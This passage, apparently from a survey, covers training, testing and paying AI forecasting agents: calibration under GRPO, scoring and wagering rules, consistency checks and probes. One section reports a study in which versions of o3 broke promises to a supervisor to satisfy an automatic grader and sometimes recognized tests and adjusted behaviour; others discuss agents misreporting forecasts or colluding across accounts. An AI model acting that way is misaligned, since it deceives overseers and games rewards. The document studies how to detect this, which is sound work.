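The researchers fixed this by adding 1 point for a right answer. The 5 percent guess now earns 0.0525 on average, and 5 percent is still the best confidence to report because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent of samples, and accuracy improved with no loss in the Brier score. Rewarding accuracy alone was worse, since it gave the model no reason to state its confidence honestly.

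### Dividing by the spread

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This keeps training updates at a similar size, which helps in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but it rewards exaggeration in forecasting.

In the earlier example with four forecasts, the standard deviation is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the lesson from the surprising outcome about three times as much as the lesson from the expected one. If the true probability is 0.7, the average advantage of the honest forecast drops to −0.03, while that of 0.9 rises to +0.38. The program now treats the event as if its probability were

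(0.7 / 0.057) / (0.7 / 0.057 + 0.3 / 0.168) ≈ 0.87.

As the model's forecasts move up, the two standard deviations grow further apart and the distortion gets worse.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, using simulated events whose true probabilities they knew. With the division, the model ended up reporting the lowest or highest probability it could for every category of event, and its calibration error was 0.239. Without the division, the error was 0.002. When they trained a language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, so a trainer who tracked only right and wrong answers would have missed the problem.

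Results on real news questions were similar. Turtel and colleagues (2025) found that with the division, 39.3 percent of forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9 percent without it. Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with several outcomes, where the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between options. In their runs, it made forecasts too extreme.

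*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) takes forecasts near 0 or 100 percent as a likely sign that a model isn't searching and reasoning properly, and suggests stopping training early. Bereket and Leskovec's simulation produced extreme forecasts without any searching or reasoning, which points to a different cause. Removing the division fixes the error, whereas stopping early would only limit the damage.

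### Answers that don't parse

When a model gives no readable probability, the trainer has to decide how to score the answer. If a missing answer gets a penalty of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5, a well-calibrated model can't improve its score by leaving the number out, but an overconfident one can. For example, a model that reports 0.9 for events that happen half the time gets an average penalty of 0.41, so it would score better by giving a garbled answer. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues used the lenient 0.25 penalty for evaluation but the maximum penalty of 1 during training.

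After they removed the division by the standard deviation, some of their model's answers also switched between English and Chinese or broke into gibberish. They added penalties for both and for missing explanations, plus a possible bonus for a good explanation. These problems became less common in a larger run, although 13.1 percent of forecasts were again in the extreme tenths. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the outcome, a model could earn it with a persuasive explanation for a poor forecast.

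In the later comparison of five rules, an unreadable answer never scored better than the worst valid forecast. At most 0.27 percent of the trained models' answers were unreadable.

### Does a trained forecaster have a reason to misreport?

Ye and colleagues prove that an agent earns the highest possible expected score only if it finds the relevant evidence in the archive and reports what that evidence supports. The proof depends on several conditions that training may not meet.

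It assumes that the evidence contains no leaks and that the forecast can't change the outcome. The second condition holds for past events, but it can fail once people act on the model's forecasts.

The recorded outcome also has to be right. In *Future-as-Label*, the model that determines the answers never sees the forecasts, and Turtel and colleagues argue that its mistakes therefore only add noise. That is true of random mistakes, but a forecaster can learn to predict systematic ones. If the answering model tends to answer no whenever an event got little news coverage, the score will reward the forecaster for predicting those wrong answers.

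The proof describes the best possible agent, which may differ from the one that a few hundred training steps produce. The five rules share an optimum, yet the models trained on them had calibration errors between 0.043 and 0.095. Training must also maximize the score itself. Dividing by the standard deviation breaks this condition, and a bonus for good explanations can too. Penalties for bad formatting are safer because, as Ye and colleagues show, they leave the best forecasting score unchanged, provided that some ideal forecaster can also follow the format.

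Even a model that met all these conditions might not be sincere. Suppose a model acts as if certain events were 90 percent likely, when only 70 percent of them happen. Scoring its stated probabilities would teach it to report 70 percent, but might leave its other decisions unchanged. Its reports would then be accurate and useful, but they wouldn't be the probabilities it acts on.

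## Testing whether an agent's forecast follows its evidence or its reward

Anyone who can run the agent, such as its developer or operator, can learn more by experiment than from its score or its trading network. A good score doesn't show that the agent reports the probabilities it acts on, and searching the trading network doesn't help if the agent trades only with strangers.

### Changing the reward

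In the experiment on OpenAI's o3 described earlier, Højmark and colleagues also trained copies of the model on documents in which the automatic grader rewarded something other than what OpenAI's leadership wanted. The two usually match, so a model behaves the same way whichever it follows. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and the leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task.

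The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, for early and late versions of o3 from one training run. The last column compares log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)) for a rate x, because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent can't move much further in that direction.

| Version | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
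| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

A model that followed the company's leadership would have a negative gap. The late version sided with the grader much more strongly than the early one. The same happened with harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over four stages of training, the grader's influence grew on average, while the balance between users, company leadership and an invented EU law changed much less, so the model had not simply become more suggestible.

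The documents have to describe both parties. In early trials they described only one, and models that the researchers had trained to please a particular party changed their behavior by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. Apparently the models acted as if the party they were trained to please would agree with the one described. When the documents described two parties in conflict, the test usually identified which one the model had been trained to please. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

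A large gap is good evidence that what the grader rewards affects a model's behavior. Finding no gap is harder to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no gap on a new model could mean that the documents had no effect.

These were coding tasks, but the design could be extended to forecasts. One copy of a model would learn from documents that the grader rewards bold probabilities and users want cautious ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. Both would then forecast the same events from the same news. If the first copy reports 0.85 where the second reports 0.70, what they learned about the grader is affecting the forecast. If the model reports its belief, both copies should give the same number. The tester would also have to check that the model recalls the documents while it forecasts, since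 Højmark and colleagues found that models could recall them when asked directly but still not use them in a task.

Mentioning the grader in the prompt would take less work, and this sometimes works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes a user who asks for a random odd number while stray text in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even ones. The model answered 4, which the grader would reward. But a model may distrust such a hint or recognize it as a test.

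### What people do when they learn the reward

A forecaster's report can also change with the reward even when the forecaster isn't trying to exploit it. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the exact probability that an urn was red and asked them to report it. A student who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Honest reporting gives the best overall chance of winning, whatever the student's attitude to risk, and the researchers told every student this.

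Some students also saw the exact chances of winning for each report. They gave a wrong probability 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for students who did not see these chances. Their wrong answers tended toward 0.5. If the true probability is 0.8, a report of 0.7 lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84 to 83 percent, but it raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36 to 51 percent. Some students seem to have accepted the small drop to protect themselves in case the urn was blue. When students had a calculator that worked out the overall chance, their answers no longer leaned toward 0.5, though they still misreported about a third of the time.

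Danz and colleagues propose that a payment rule should be "behaviorally" incentive compatible, meaning that it produces honest reports in practice as well as in theory. The rule they tested failed both of their minimum conditions, which are that telling people about the incentives should make their reports more truthful, and that most people who choose among the payoffs alone should pick the one that theory says is best.

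When an agent's forecast changes with the reward, the tester should therefore check the direction of the change. A move toward 0.5 suggests caution or confusion, while a move toward the answer the grader supposedly prefers suggests reward-seeking. The urn question would also work for AI agents, because the tester knows the right answer. If an agent reports 0.8 when the prompt gives only the probability, but 0.95 when the prompt also describes the payment, the payment is distorting the report.

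### Changing the evidence

The opposite experiment keeps the reward fixed and changes the evidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that reads a set of articles, answers a question about the future and states its confidence. They removed one article at a time and averaged the model's stated confidence over three runs. The average changed by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases.

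The model clearly used its evidence, but not very critically. When the researchers added one misleading article, written by another model, the forecast followed it on 84 percent of questions, and the model openly cited the false article on almost all of these. When it resisted, it usually mentioned the article and rejected it. An agent can thus be sincere but easy to fool, which matters if someone trading against it can also publish news.

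Reading the agent's explanation cannot replace this test. In 23 percent of the 460 cases, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs with the same articles. A larger model in the same family gave its usual answer on 67 percent of questions when researchers made it answer without reasoning, and its confidence barely changed.

It is harder to say how far a forecast should move. If the agent would see a headline three times as often before a rate cut as before a hold, the headline should triple the odds of a cut. A forecast of 0.4, which is odds of 2 to 3, should then rise to odds of 2 to 1, or about 0.67. But for most headlines, nobody knows how those two frequencies compare.

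A tester can instead compare the agent's forecast today with its forecasts after each possible piece of news. Suppose the agent gives a strong jobs report tomorrow a probability of 0.3. In separate conversations, it gives a rate rise a probability of 0.8 after a strong report and 0.2 after a weak one. Today's forecast should then be

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

If the agent says 0.55, at least one of its numbers is wrong, and the tester knows this before the report comes out.

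An agent that answers 0.5 to everything for a participation fee passes this check, because 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5. It fails the simpler test of adding or removing an article, because its forecast never moves. But a forecast can also stay the same for good reasons, for instance because another article contains the same fact. And an agent that adds 10 points to every forecast to please a client can pass the simpler test, because its forecasts still move in the right direction by about the right amount.

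### Checking linked questions

Suppose an agent gives candidate A a 30 percent chance of winning an election, candidate B a 25 percent chance, and "A or B" a 65 percent chance. Only one candidate can win, so the last number should be 55 percent. If the agent will trade at its own probabilities, a trader can buy a $1 contract on A from it for 30 cents and one on B for 25 cents, and sell it a $1 contract on "A or B" for 65 cents. The table shows the trader's profit in cents.

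| Winner | Contract on A | Contract on B | Contract sold on "A or B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +70 | −25 | −35 | +10 |
| B | −30 | +75 | −35 | +10 |
| Anyone else | −30 | −25 | +65 | +10 |

The agent loses 10 cents whoever wins. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

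In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure inconsistency as the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar of contracts, counting each contract at its $1 face value. In the election example, the profit is 10 cents on three contracts, or 3.3 cents per dollar. Correspondingly, 3.3 points is the smallest change that would make the forecasts consistent. Raising both single forecasts by 3.3 points and lowering the joint one by 3.3 gives 33.3, 28.3 and 61.7 percent, which add up apart from rounding.

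The researchers showed 15 models the last 60 days of returns for a stock and asked 14 questions about the next day, each in a separate conversation. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. A trader could guarantee a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar against the most consistent model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents against the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between them. The more consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

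GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the researchers added short, irrelevant notes from the user, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most notes increased the guaranteed profit, and the worst raised it about tenfold. The notes contained no evidence about the stock, so the model also failed to respond sensibly to evidence. Chance played little part, since 95 percent of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

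The check is good at catching idle agents. An agent that answers 0.5 to all three election questions is certain to lose 50 cents, because someone can sell it bets on A and B separately and buy a bet on "A or B" from it. An agent that copies market prices would usually pass, since traders have already removed most contradictions between those prices. An agent can also pass with inaccurate forecasts, for example if it is certain of one absurd outcome and answers every question accordingly.

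Developers can also train for consistency directly. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) combined a Brier score with a penalty for any profit a simulated trader could lock in. This training cut the typical contradiction between a statement and its negation from 0.282 to 0.0015, but raised accuracy on facts only from 83.2 to 84.8 percent. When Chandak and colleagues trained their forecasting model on outcomes alone, contradictions fell by 15 percent overall, but those between an event and its negation became 46 percent worse.

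### Comparing probabilities with bets

Agents often publish excellent forecasts and lose money on them. This looks suspicious, because a trader who believes what they report should bet accordingly. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier experiment, Prediction Arena, gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, and each lost between 16 and 31 percent.

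Poor bet sizing can explain such losses. In Hanson's automated market, an agent knows when to stop buying, because the price reaches its own forecast. On an exchange with an order book, it has to choose an amount. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show that a forecaster can turn better accuracy into profit by betting in proportion to its disagreement with the market. If the price is b and the forecast is r, the agent buys 2(r − b) yes shares, or no shares if the number is negative. If the true probability is p and the purchase doesn't move the price, the expected profit is

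2(r − b)(p − b) = [(b − p)² − (r − p)²] + (r − b)².

The part in square brackets is the expected Alpha Score from Foresight Arena, which measures how much more accurate the forecast is than the price. The last term is the squared distance between the two, which is never negative.

The formula explains how an accurate agent can lose money. Suppose ten contracts each cost 50 cents. The agent correctly forecasts a probability of 0.80 for one of them. For each of the other nine, it forecasts 0.52, but the true probability is 0.46. Overall, the agent is more accurate than the market, with a total expected Alpha Score of 0.072. If it buys one share of each contract, it expects to gain 30 cents on the first and lose 4 cents on each of the others, a net loss of 6 cents. If it follows the formula, it expects to gain about 17 cents.

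An agent may believe its forecasts even if it buys one share at a forecast of 0.52 and also just one at 0.80. It may be using a bad rule for sizing bets, or a fixed bet size that its operator never changed.

An agent can also profit when its forecasts are worse than the market's. If the price is 0.5, the true probability is 0.6 and the agent says 0.9, its forecast is further from the truth than the price is, but it still bets in the right direction because the true probability is also above the price. Gu and colleagues tested the rule on past forecasts by 18 models, using real buying and selling prices but assuming the bets would not move them. The table divides the return on the money bet into the two parts of the formula.

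| Model | From accuracy | From distance to the price | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7% | +27.2% | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3% | +16.7% | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9% | +15.9% | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −15.4% | +32.2% | +16.8% |

Other betting rules did worse with the same forecasts. Claude Fable 5 would have lost about 19 percent by making one bet per event, on the outcome where its forecast differed most from the price. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have lost almost everything by sizing its bets with the full Kelly formula, which treats the forecast as the true probability.

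Wang and colleagues' replay of 58 archived Polymarket trades seems to contradict this. Betting in proportion to the disagreement lost 55.5 percent, while betting equal amounts lost 10.7 percent. But their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5, so the largest disagreements were probably the largest mistakes. Wang and colleagues made 15.9 percent only by discarding 16 trades and betting a quarter of the Kelly amount on the rest. With so few trades, luck could account for much of the difference.

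The size of a bet may not come from the model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month record of two groups of agents that managed real money, concludes that the surrounding software shaped their behavior more than the models' reasoning did. For example, a slider fixed how much the agents borrowed to trade, even as the market's volatility changed almost sixfold.

Total losses can mislead too. In a simulation in *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), a small OpenAI model lost $111, while a program that traded at random lost $5. But the model traded 2,077 contracts and the program traded 83, so the model lost slightly less per contract.

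A fairer test adapts the method of Yamin and colleagues, who checked whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. An agent might say 0.60 in many markets where the price is 0.50. If its $1 bets in those markets win 55 percent of the time and its $10 bets win 75 percent, it knew more than it reported. A clumsy rule for sizing bets would produce this pattern only if it happened to use information about the event. A tester would need hundreds of similar bets, and a positive result could still mean that the agent expresses its beliefs badly rather than hiding them.

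### Reading the model's activations

As a language model runs, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that uses these numbers to estimate something, such as the probability that the model's answer is right. If a probe could read an agent's belief directly, a tester would only have to compare that belief with the forecast the agent reported.

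Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on Eternis-Forecaster 8B to predict whether the model's answers would turn out to be correct. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model's stated confidence was 93 percent, its answers were correct 70 percent of the time. The calibration gap between probe and stated confidence was even wider on two larger open models.

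The researchers trained the probe on outcomes, so it could have learned to correct the model's overconfidence. Its result therefore doesn't show that the model privately believed 70 percent and reported 93. Anyone with the same outcomes could make a similar correction with a chart that converts 93 to 70. On mathematics problems, correcting one model's stated confidence this way gave slightly better calibration than the probe. On the forecasting questions, the probe was also no better than stated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

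The probe was more informative when the researchers changed the evidence. In 107 cases, removing an article moved the forecast but left the written reasoning unchanged. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5 percent of those cases, so it detected influences that the reasoning omitted. The researchers' term for the probe, "lie detector", is misleading because the model had no reason to lie about its forecast.

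In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), probes of the models' activations also estimated hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's possible cards, more accurately than the models' own answers did. But *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that asking a model about a belief adds words to its input and changes its internal state, so a probe may detect something that the question created.

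Current evidence therefore supports using probes to estimate whether a forecast is reliable and to find evidence omitted from the model's explanation, but not yet to decide whether a forecast is sincere. That would require training a probe differently. A tester could train it to reproduce the model's reports when no reward depends on them, then introduce a reward for bold forecasts. If the model's reported probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9 while the probe's estimate stayed near 0.7, that would suggest misreporting, provided the reward hadn't affected the probe's output in some other way.

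Probes may add little for the most capable models when those models have no reason to misreport. Smolin and Wilder found that a single stated probability already captured most of what those models' other answers revealed.

### When the agent recognizes a test

An agent that knows someone is testing it may behave differently. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed a conflict between the grader and the users and concluded that it was a test. One decided to side with the users because it thought graders would reward that. Another called the grader's stated preference a trap. A third, GPT-5.5, wrote its code the way the users wanted. A tester who looked only at the results would have counted all three as indifferent to the grader. Because the researchers selected these examples by hand, the examples don't show how often this happens.

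This is one reason they taught the models about the grader through training documents and not in the prompt. They searched all their results and found no clear case of a model doubting the planted facts, but they warn that more capable models might.

Consistency checks have a similar weakness. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared. An agent that spots linked questions can make its answers agree without changing how it forecasts the rest of the time, so a tester should ask the linked questions in separate conversations, mixed with ordinary work.

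An agent that recognizes a test will probably try to look sincere, so failing is more informative than passing. Experiments inside normal trading are harder to recognize. For example, when Omenstrat picks a forecasting tool at random, its evidence changes while real money is at stake, and nothing distinguishes those trades from any others.

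## Payment rules that leave nothing for an uninformed agent

A sponsor who buys forecasts from strangers can rarely run experiments on their agents, but can choose a payment rule that gives uninformed agents no reason to take part. Suppose the public estimate of an event's probability is b. An agent with no other evidence can't do better than believe b, so the rule should give every possible report an expected payment of zero or less at probability b. This should hold even if the agent opens a thousand accounts or colludes with other participants.

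The squared-error scheme from the first section, which pays $10 × (1 − (r − x)²), pays agents who have no information. An account that reports 0.5 on an even-odds event gets $7.50, so a thousand accounts get $7,500. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) notes that paying each agent by a separate scoring rule does not protect against an agent splitting itself across several accounts.

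Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) point out in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* that payment rules under which agents can never lose money reward uninformed and even misinformed forecasters. Smaller payments don't solve this problem, so agents have to put some money at risk.

### Forecasters who bet against each other

In Lambert and colleagues' mechanism, each agent submits a report p and a wager w. The outcome x is 1 or 0, and the agent's score is s = 1 − (p − x)². The agent's profit or loss is

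w × (s − average score of all agents, weighted by their wagers).

The agents' gains and losses add up to zero, so the sponsor pays nothing, and no agent can lose more than it wagered. Honest reporting is best for an agent that wouldn't change its mind after seeing the other agents' reports.

The result is the same as if every pair of agents settled separately. If W is the total amount wagered, agent i receives from agent j

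(wᵢwⱼ / W) × ((pⱼ − x)² − (pᵢ − x)²).

Extra accounts don't help an operator. If an operator splits a $10 wager between two accounts with the same report, no money passes between them, and together they receive what one account would have received. If their reports differ, any payment between them stays with the operator, and each dollar wagered against outsiders still has the highest expected payoff when the account reports what the operator actually believes.

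Lambert and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only smooth way to redistribute wagers with all of these properties. It treats all agents alike, depends only on relative wagers, and gives agents no advantage for splitting their wagers across accounts. It also pays an agent more when its own report is closer to the truth and less when a rival's is.

### A sure profit from averaging

The rule needs to change because it can guarantee a profit to an agent that knows nothing. Suppose two agents wager $1 each, one reporting 0.2 and the other 0.8. A third agent, which knows nothing about the event, wagers $1 and reports 0.5. Whether or not the event happens, the third agent scores 0.75 and the average score is 0.69, so it makes 6 cents. Each of the other two ends up 3 cents worse off than if the third had not taken part.

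*Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, by Chen, Devanur and colleagues, shows that such a profit exists whenever the other agents disagree. An agent that reports the others' weighted average earns a profit equal to its wager times the others' share of the total wagered times the variance of their reports. Here that is 1 × 2/3 × 0.09 = 0.06. In this example, any report from 0.42 to 0.58 makes a profit whatever the outcome.

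They fix this by comparing each agent's score with the score that the other agents' average report would have earned, instead of with the average of the other agents' scores. The table shows each agent's profit in cents under both rules.

| | Original rule: event happens | Original rule: it doesn't | Repaired rule: event happens | Repaired rule: it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 0.2 | −33 | +27 | −34.5 | +25.5 |
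| Reports 0.8 | +27 | −33 | +25.5 | −34.5 |
| Reports 0.5 | +6 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sponsor | 0 | 0 | +9 | +9 |

Copying the average now earns nothing, just as copying the price earns nothing in Foresight Arena. Splitting an account lowers an agent's expected earnings, because the rule then partly compares the agent's two accounts with each other. For example, if an agent believes 0.8 and wagers $1 when others have wagered $2 on 0.5, it expects to earn 6 cents from one account but only 4.8 cents in total if it splits the dollar between two. For the same reason, separate agents who agree earn more by pooling their money in one account, and the sponsor then can't see how many of them held that view.

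The 9 cents that the sponsor keeps come from the agents who disagreed, which makes taking part less attractive to them. The repair also means that an agent no longer always does worse when a rival improves. If three agents with equal wagers report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the middle one expects no profit, because the others' average is also 0.4. If the first agent then changes its report to 0.4, the others' average rises to 0.55 and the middle agent expects to gain. Chen and colleagues prove that if payments change smoothly with the report, nobody loses when all agents agree, and a rival's improvement always hurts, then an agent can make a sure profit.

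*Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) instead pairs agents at random. With ordinary Brier scores, this makes the averager's profit uncertain but doesn't remove it. An agent that reports 0.5 and is paired with one that reports 0.2 or 0.8 either gains 19.5 cents or loses 10.5, for an average gain of 4.5 cents.

Chen and colleagues note that in a single round of simultaneous bets, nobody can see the average they would need to report. This may not protect a sponsor from an operator who can estimate its rivals' reports by running the public models they use.

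### A version for language models

Under the original rule, an agent that expects to beat the average should bet as much as it can, and any other agent should bet nothing. The size of a wager therefore reveals little. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, add a charge that grows with the square of the wager. An agent receives

w × (s − comparison score − cw),

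where c is a constant that the sponsor chooses. If the agent expects to beat the comparison score by A, its best wager is A/(2c), or zero if A is negative. The sponsor can then use the wagers as weights when it averages the forecasts. In the researchers' tests, small networks learned to set each model's wager from its internal state and past payouts. The weighted forecasts were about as accurate as those from methods that could see inside all the models at once.

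The payments no longer add up to zero. With scores between 0 and 1, the sponsor can lose up to 1/(4c), and an uninformed operator with two accounts can sometimes collect part of that. Suppose c is 0.1 per dollar, the event has even odds, and the only other agent has wagered 1 cent on 0.5. The operator wagers 5 cents on a report of 1 from one account and 80 cents on 0.5 from another. The report of 1 lowers the average score that the larger wager has to beat. The first account loses 1.3 cents on average and the second gains 7.5.

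The trick works even in the version that rules out sure profits for a single agent, because the proofs treat every account as a separate participant. With these wagers, it stops being profitable once honest agents wager about 3 cents in total, so it is mainly a danger on questions where agents nearly agree and therefore bet very little.

### Deals between experts

Experts can also profit by coordinating their reports. Suppose a sponsor pays each of two experts 1 − (p − x)² dollars, and one believes the event has probability 0.2 while the other believes 0.8. If they report honestly, they receive $1.32 in total whether or not the event happens. If both report 0.5, they receive $1.50. They can share the extra 18 cents, and an agent that knows nothing about the event could take a cut for arranging the deal.

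Chun and Shachter showed in 2011 that under every strictly proper scoring rule, experts who disagree can coordinate their reports and earn more in total whatever the outcome. The repaired wagering rule also allows this. In the table above, the agents at 0.2 and 0.8 together lose 9 cents in either outcome, which they could avoid by both reporting 0.5. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) explain in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* that such coordination keeps the sponsor from learning that the experts disagreed, giving more weight to the one it trusts, or building up a record of who was right.

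An operator who runs several copies of a model can coordinate their forecasts without negotiating. When the copies disagree, as they often do, the operator can submit their average forecast from every account, so the sponsor pays for each account's forecast but learns only the average.

For two experts the solution is simple. The sponsor pays each one their own score minus the other's, so their total is always zero and no deal can raise it. With more experts, a subgroup could still collude at the expense of the rest. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the following payment prevents this for any number of experts m:

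own score − (m − 1)² × (score of the others' average report) + α × (the others' average probability for what happened).

For a yes-or-no event, the score is 1 − 2(p − x)², and α must be negative or at least 4(m − 1)². The payment is still strictly proper because an expert's report affects only the first term.

For example, if a third expert reports 0.5 and α is −1, the experts at 0.2 and 0.8 together receive −4 whether or not the event happens. They receive the same total if both report 0.5. (The sponsor can add a constant to make the payments positive.) Their total depends only on their average report, so they gain nothing by hiding a disagreement. If both report 0.6, they receive −4.5 if the event happens and −3.5 if it doesn't, which is a gamble rather than a sure gain.

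The rule becomes impractical in a large group. With 101 experts, the accuracy of the others counts 10,000 times as much as an expert's own. If the sponsor scales all payments to fit within a range of $100, an expert's best possible report earns only about one cent more than the worst. The rule also doesn't screen out uninformed experts, since the constant that makes payments acceptable to informed experts may attract everyone else.

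Experts may also accept a deal that isn't certain to pay, if each expects it to raise their total. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) presents two mechanisms that prevent this, but both rely on randomness. It is an open question whether a rule without randomness can do the same.

### Hiring only experts who know something

A sponsor who wants to hire a single expert has no other reports to compare with that expert's. Ideally, an informed expert would accept the contract and an uninformed one would turn it down. *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) starts from a theorem by Olszewski and Sandroni, which shows that, in general, if a contract guarantees an informed expert a profit, an uninformed one has a strategy that guarantees a profit too.

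Suppose a sponsor charges a fee of 0.70 and pays 1 − (r − x)² for a forecast r, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who knows the true probability p and reports it expects to earn 0.30 − p(1 − p) after the fee, which is at least 0.05 for every p. But an agent who knows nothing can also earn 0.05 for certain by reporting 0.5.

If the sponsor raises the fee to 0.75, the uninformed agent earns nothing and the expert expects to earn (p − 0.5)², which is zero only when the expert knows that the probability is exactly 0.5. A sponsor who already believed 0.5 has little reason to pay to learn that. Babaioff and colleagues respond to the theorem by reconsidering what makes someone an expert, and the example fits the title of their paper, "Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued."

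The same idea greatly reduces the cost of the research in the first section, which cost 50 cents and moved an agent's belief from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3. Suppose the sponsor pays

$20 × ((0.5 − x)² − (r − x)²)

and charges 20 cents to enter. The agent that does the research expects 80 cents from the formula and keeps 10 cents after paying for the research and the entry fee. An idle agent loses 20 cents. The sponsor spends 60 cents on average, compared with $15.80 under the rule that paid $20 × (1 − squared error) for the same information.

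This works only if the sponsor's starting estimate is as good as the public one. If the sponsor uses 0.5 when a market elsewhere shows 0.6, an agent can copy the market and expect to earn 20 cents, which exactly covers the entry fee. With a larger gap, copying would be profitable.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A sponsor might prefer to hire an agent whose whole record is calibrated, which means that events it gave a 30 percent chance happened about 30 percent of the time. An agent can often pass this test by reporting the base rate every time. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that an agent that picks its forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run for any sequence of events, without knowing anything about them.

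The agent has to randomize its forecasts, because every predictable forecasting method fails on some sequence of outcomes. One such sequence has rain whenever the agent gives rain less than a 50 percent chance and dry weather otherwise.

A random method can work by balancing past errors. Suppose it rained on 6 of the 10 days when the agent forecast 40 percent, and on 3 of the 10 days when it forecast 50 percent. The lower forecast has been too low and the higher one too high, so the agent flips a coin to choose between them. If it rains, forecasting 40 percent makes the first error worse, while forecasting 50 percent reduces the second. Dry weather has the opposite effects. Either way, the effects nearly cancel on average, so the errors stay small relative to the growing number of forecasts.

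Adding more tests may not help. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows the list of calibration tests can pass them all at once, even if the list is infinite, as long as the tests can be numbered. According to Feinberg and Lambert's *Mostly calibrated* (2015), an uninformed forecaster can game any test of this kind that always passes true experts, whatever the true probabilities are. They construct a calibration test that nobody can game, but it fails true experts in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

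A sponsor with several forecasters can check each one's calibration separately for each forecast the others made. Stewart and a coauthor (2008) call this cross-calibration. Suppose one agent always says 30 percent and another says either 90 or 10. If it rains on 90 percent of the days when the second agent says 90, the first agent fails on those days, even though its overall record looks perfect. A true expert is guaranteed to pass, whatever the others do, and a false one fails except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

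A sponsor can decide what to pay more simply by scoring forecasts relative to the public estimate, here the starting price. An agent that always reports a base rate of 30 percent may be perfectly calibrated, but it earns nothing if the starting price was already 30 percent.

### Who should pay the informed agents

In a self-financed pool, wagers only move money between participants, so a rule that drives away uninformed agents leaves informed agents with nobody to win from. In their model of rational bettors, Lambert and colleagues assume that some people bet for fun. An operator who runs agents for profit is unlikely to bet for fun, so a sponsor has to put money in.

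Lambert and colleagues describe two ways to do so. The sponsor can add a fixed sum to the pool, or it can bet its own money on its own estimate and expect to lose to anyone who knows more. Suppose 100 agents wager $1 each on an event whose probability the sponsor estimates at 0.5. The true probability is 0.7, which 99 of the agents know and report. The table shows the last agent's expected profit in cents for three possible reports. The final column shows the sponsor's expected cost if all 100 agents report 0.7.

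| Subsidy | Reports 0.7 | Reports 0.5 | Reports the average of all other bets | Sponsor's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −4.0 | 0 | $0 |
| $50 added to the pool | +50 | +44 | +50 | $50 |
| $50 bet on 0.5 | +1.3 | −2.6 | +0.9 | $1.33 |
| $50 bet on 0.5, repaired rule | +0.4 | −3.5 | 0 | $0.45 |

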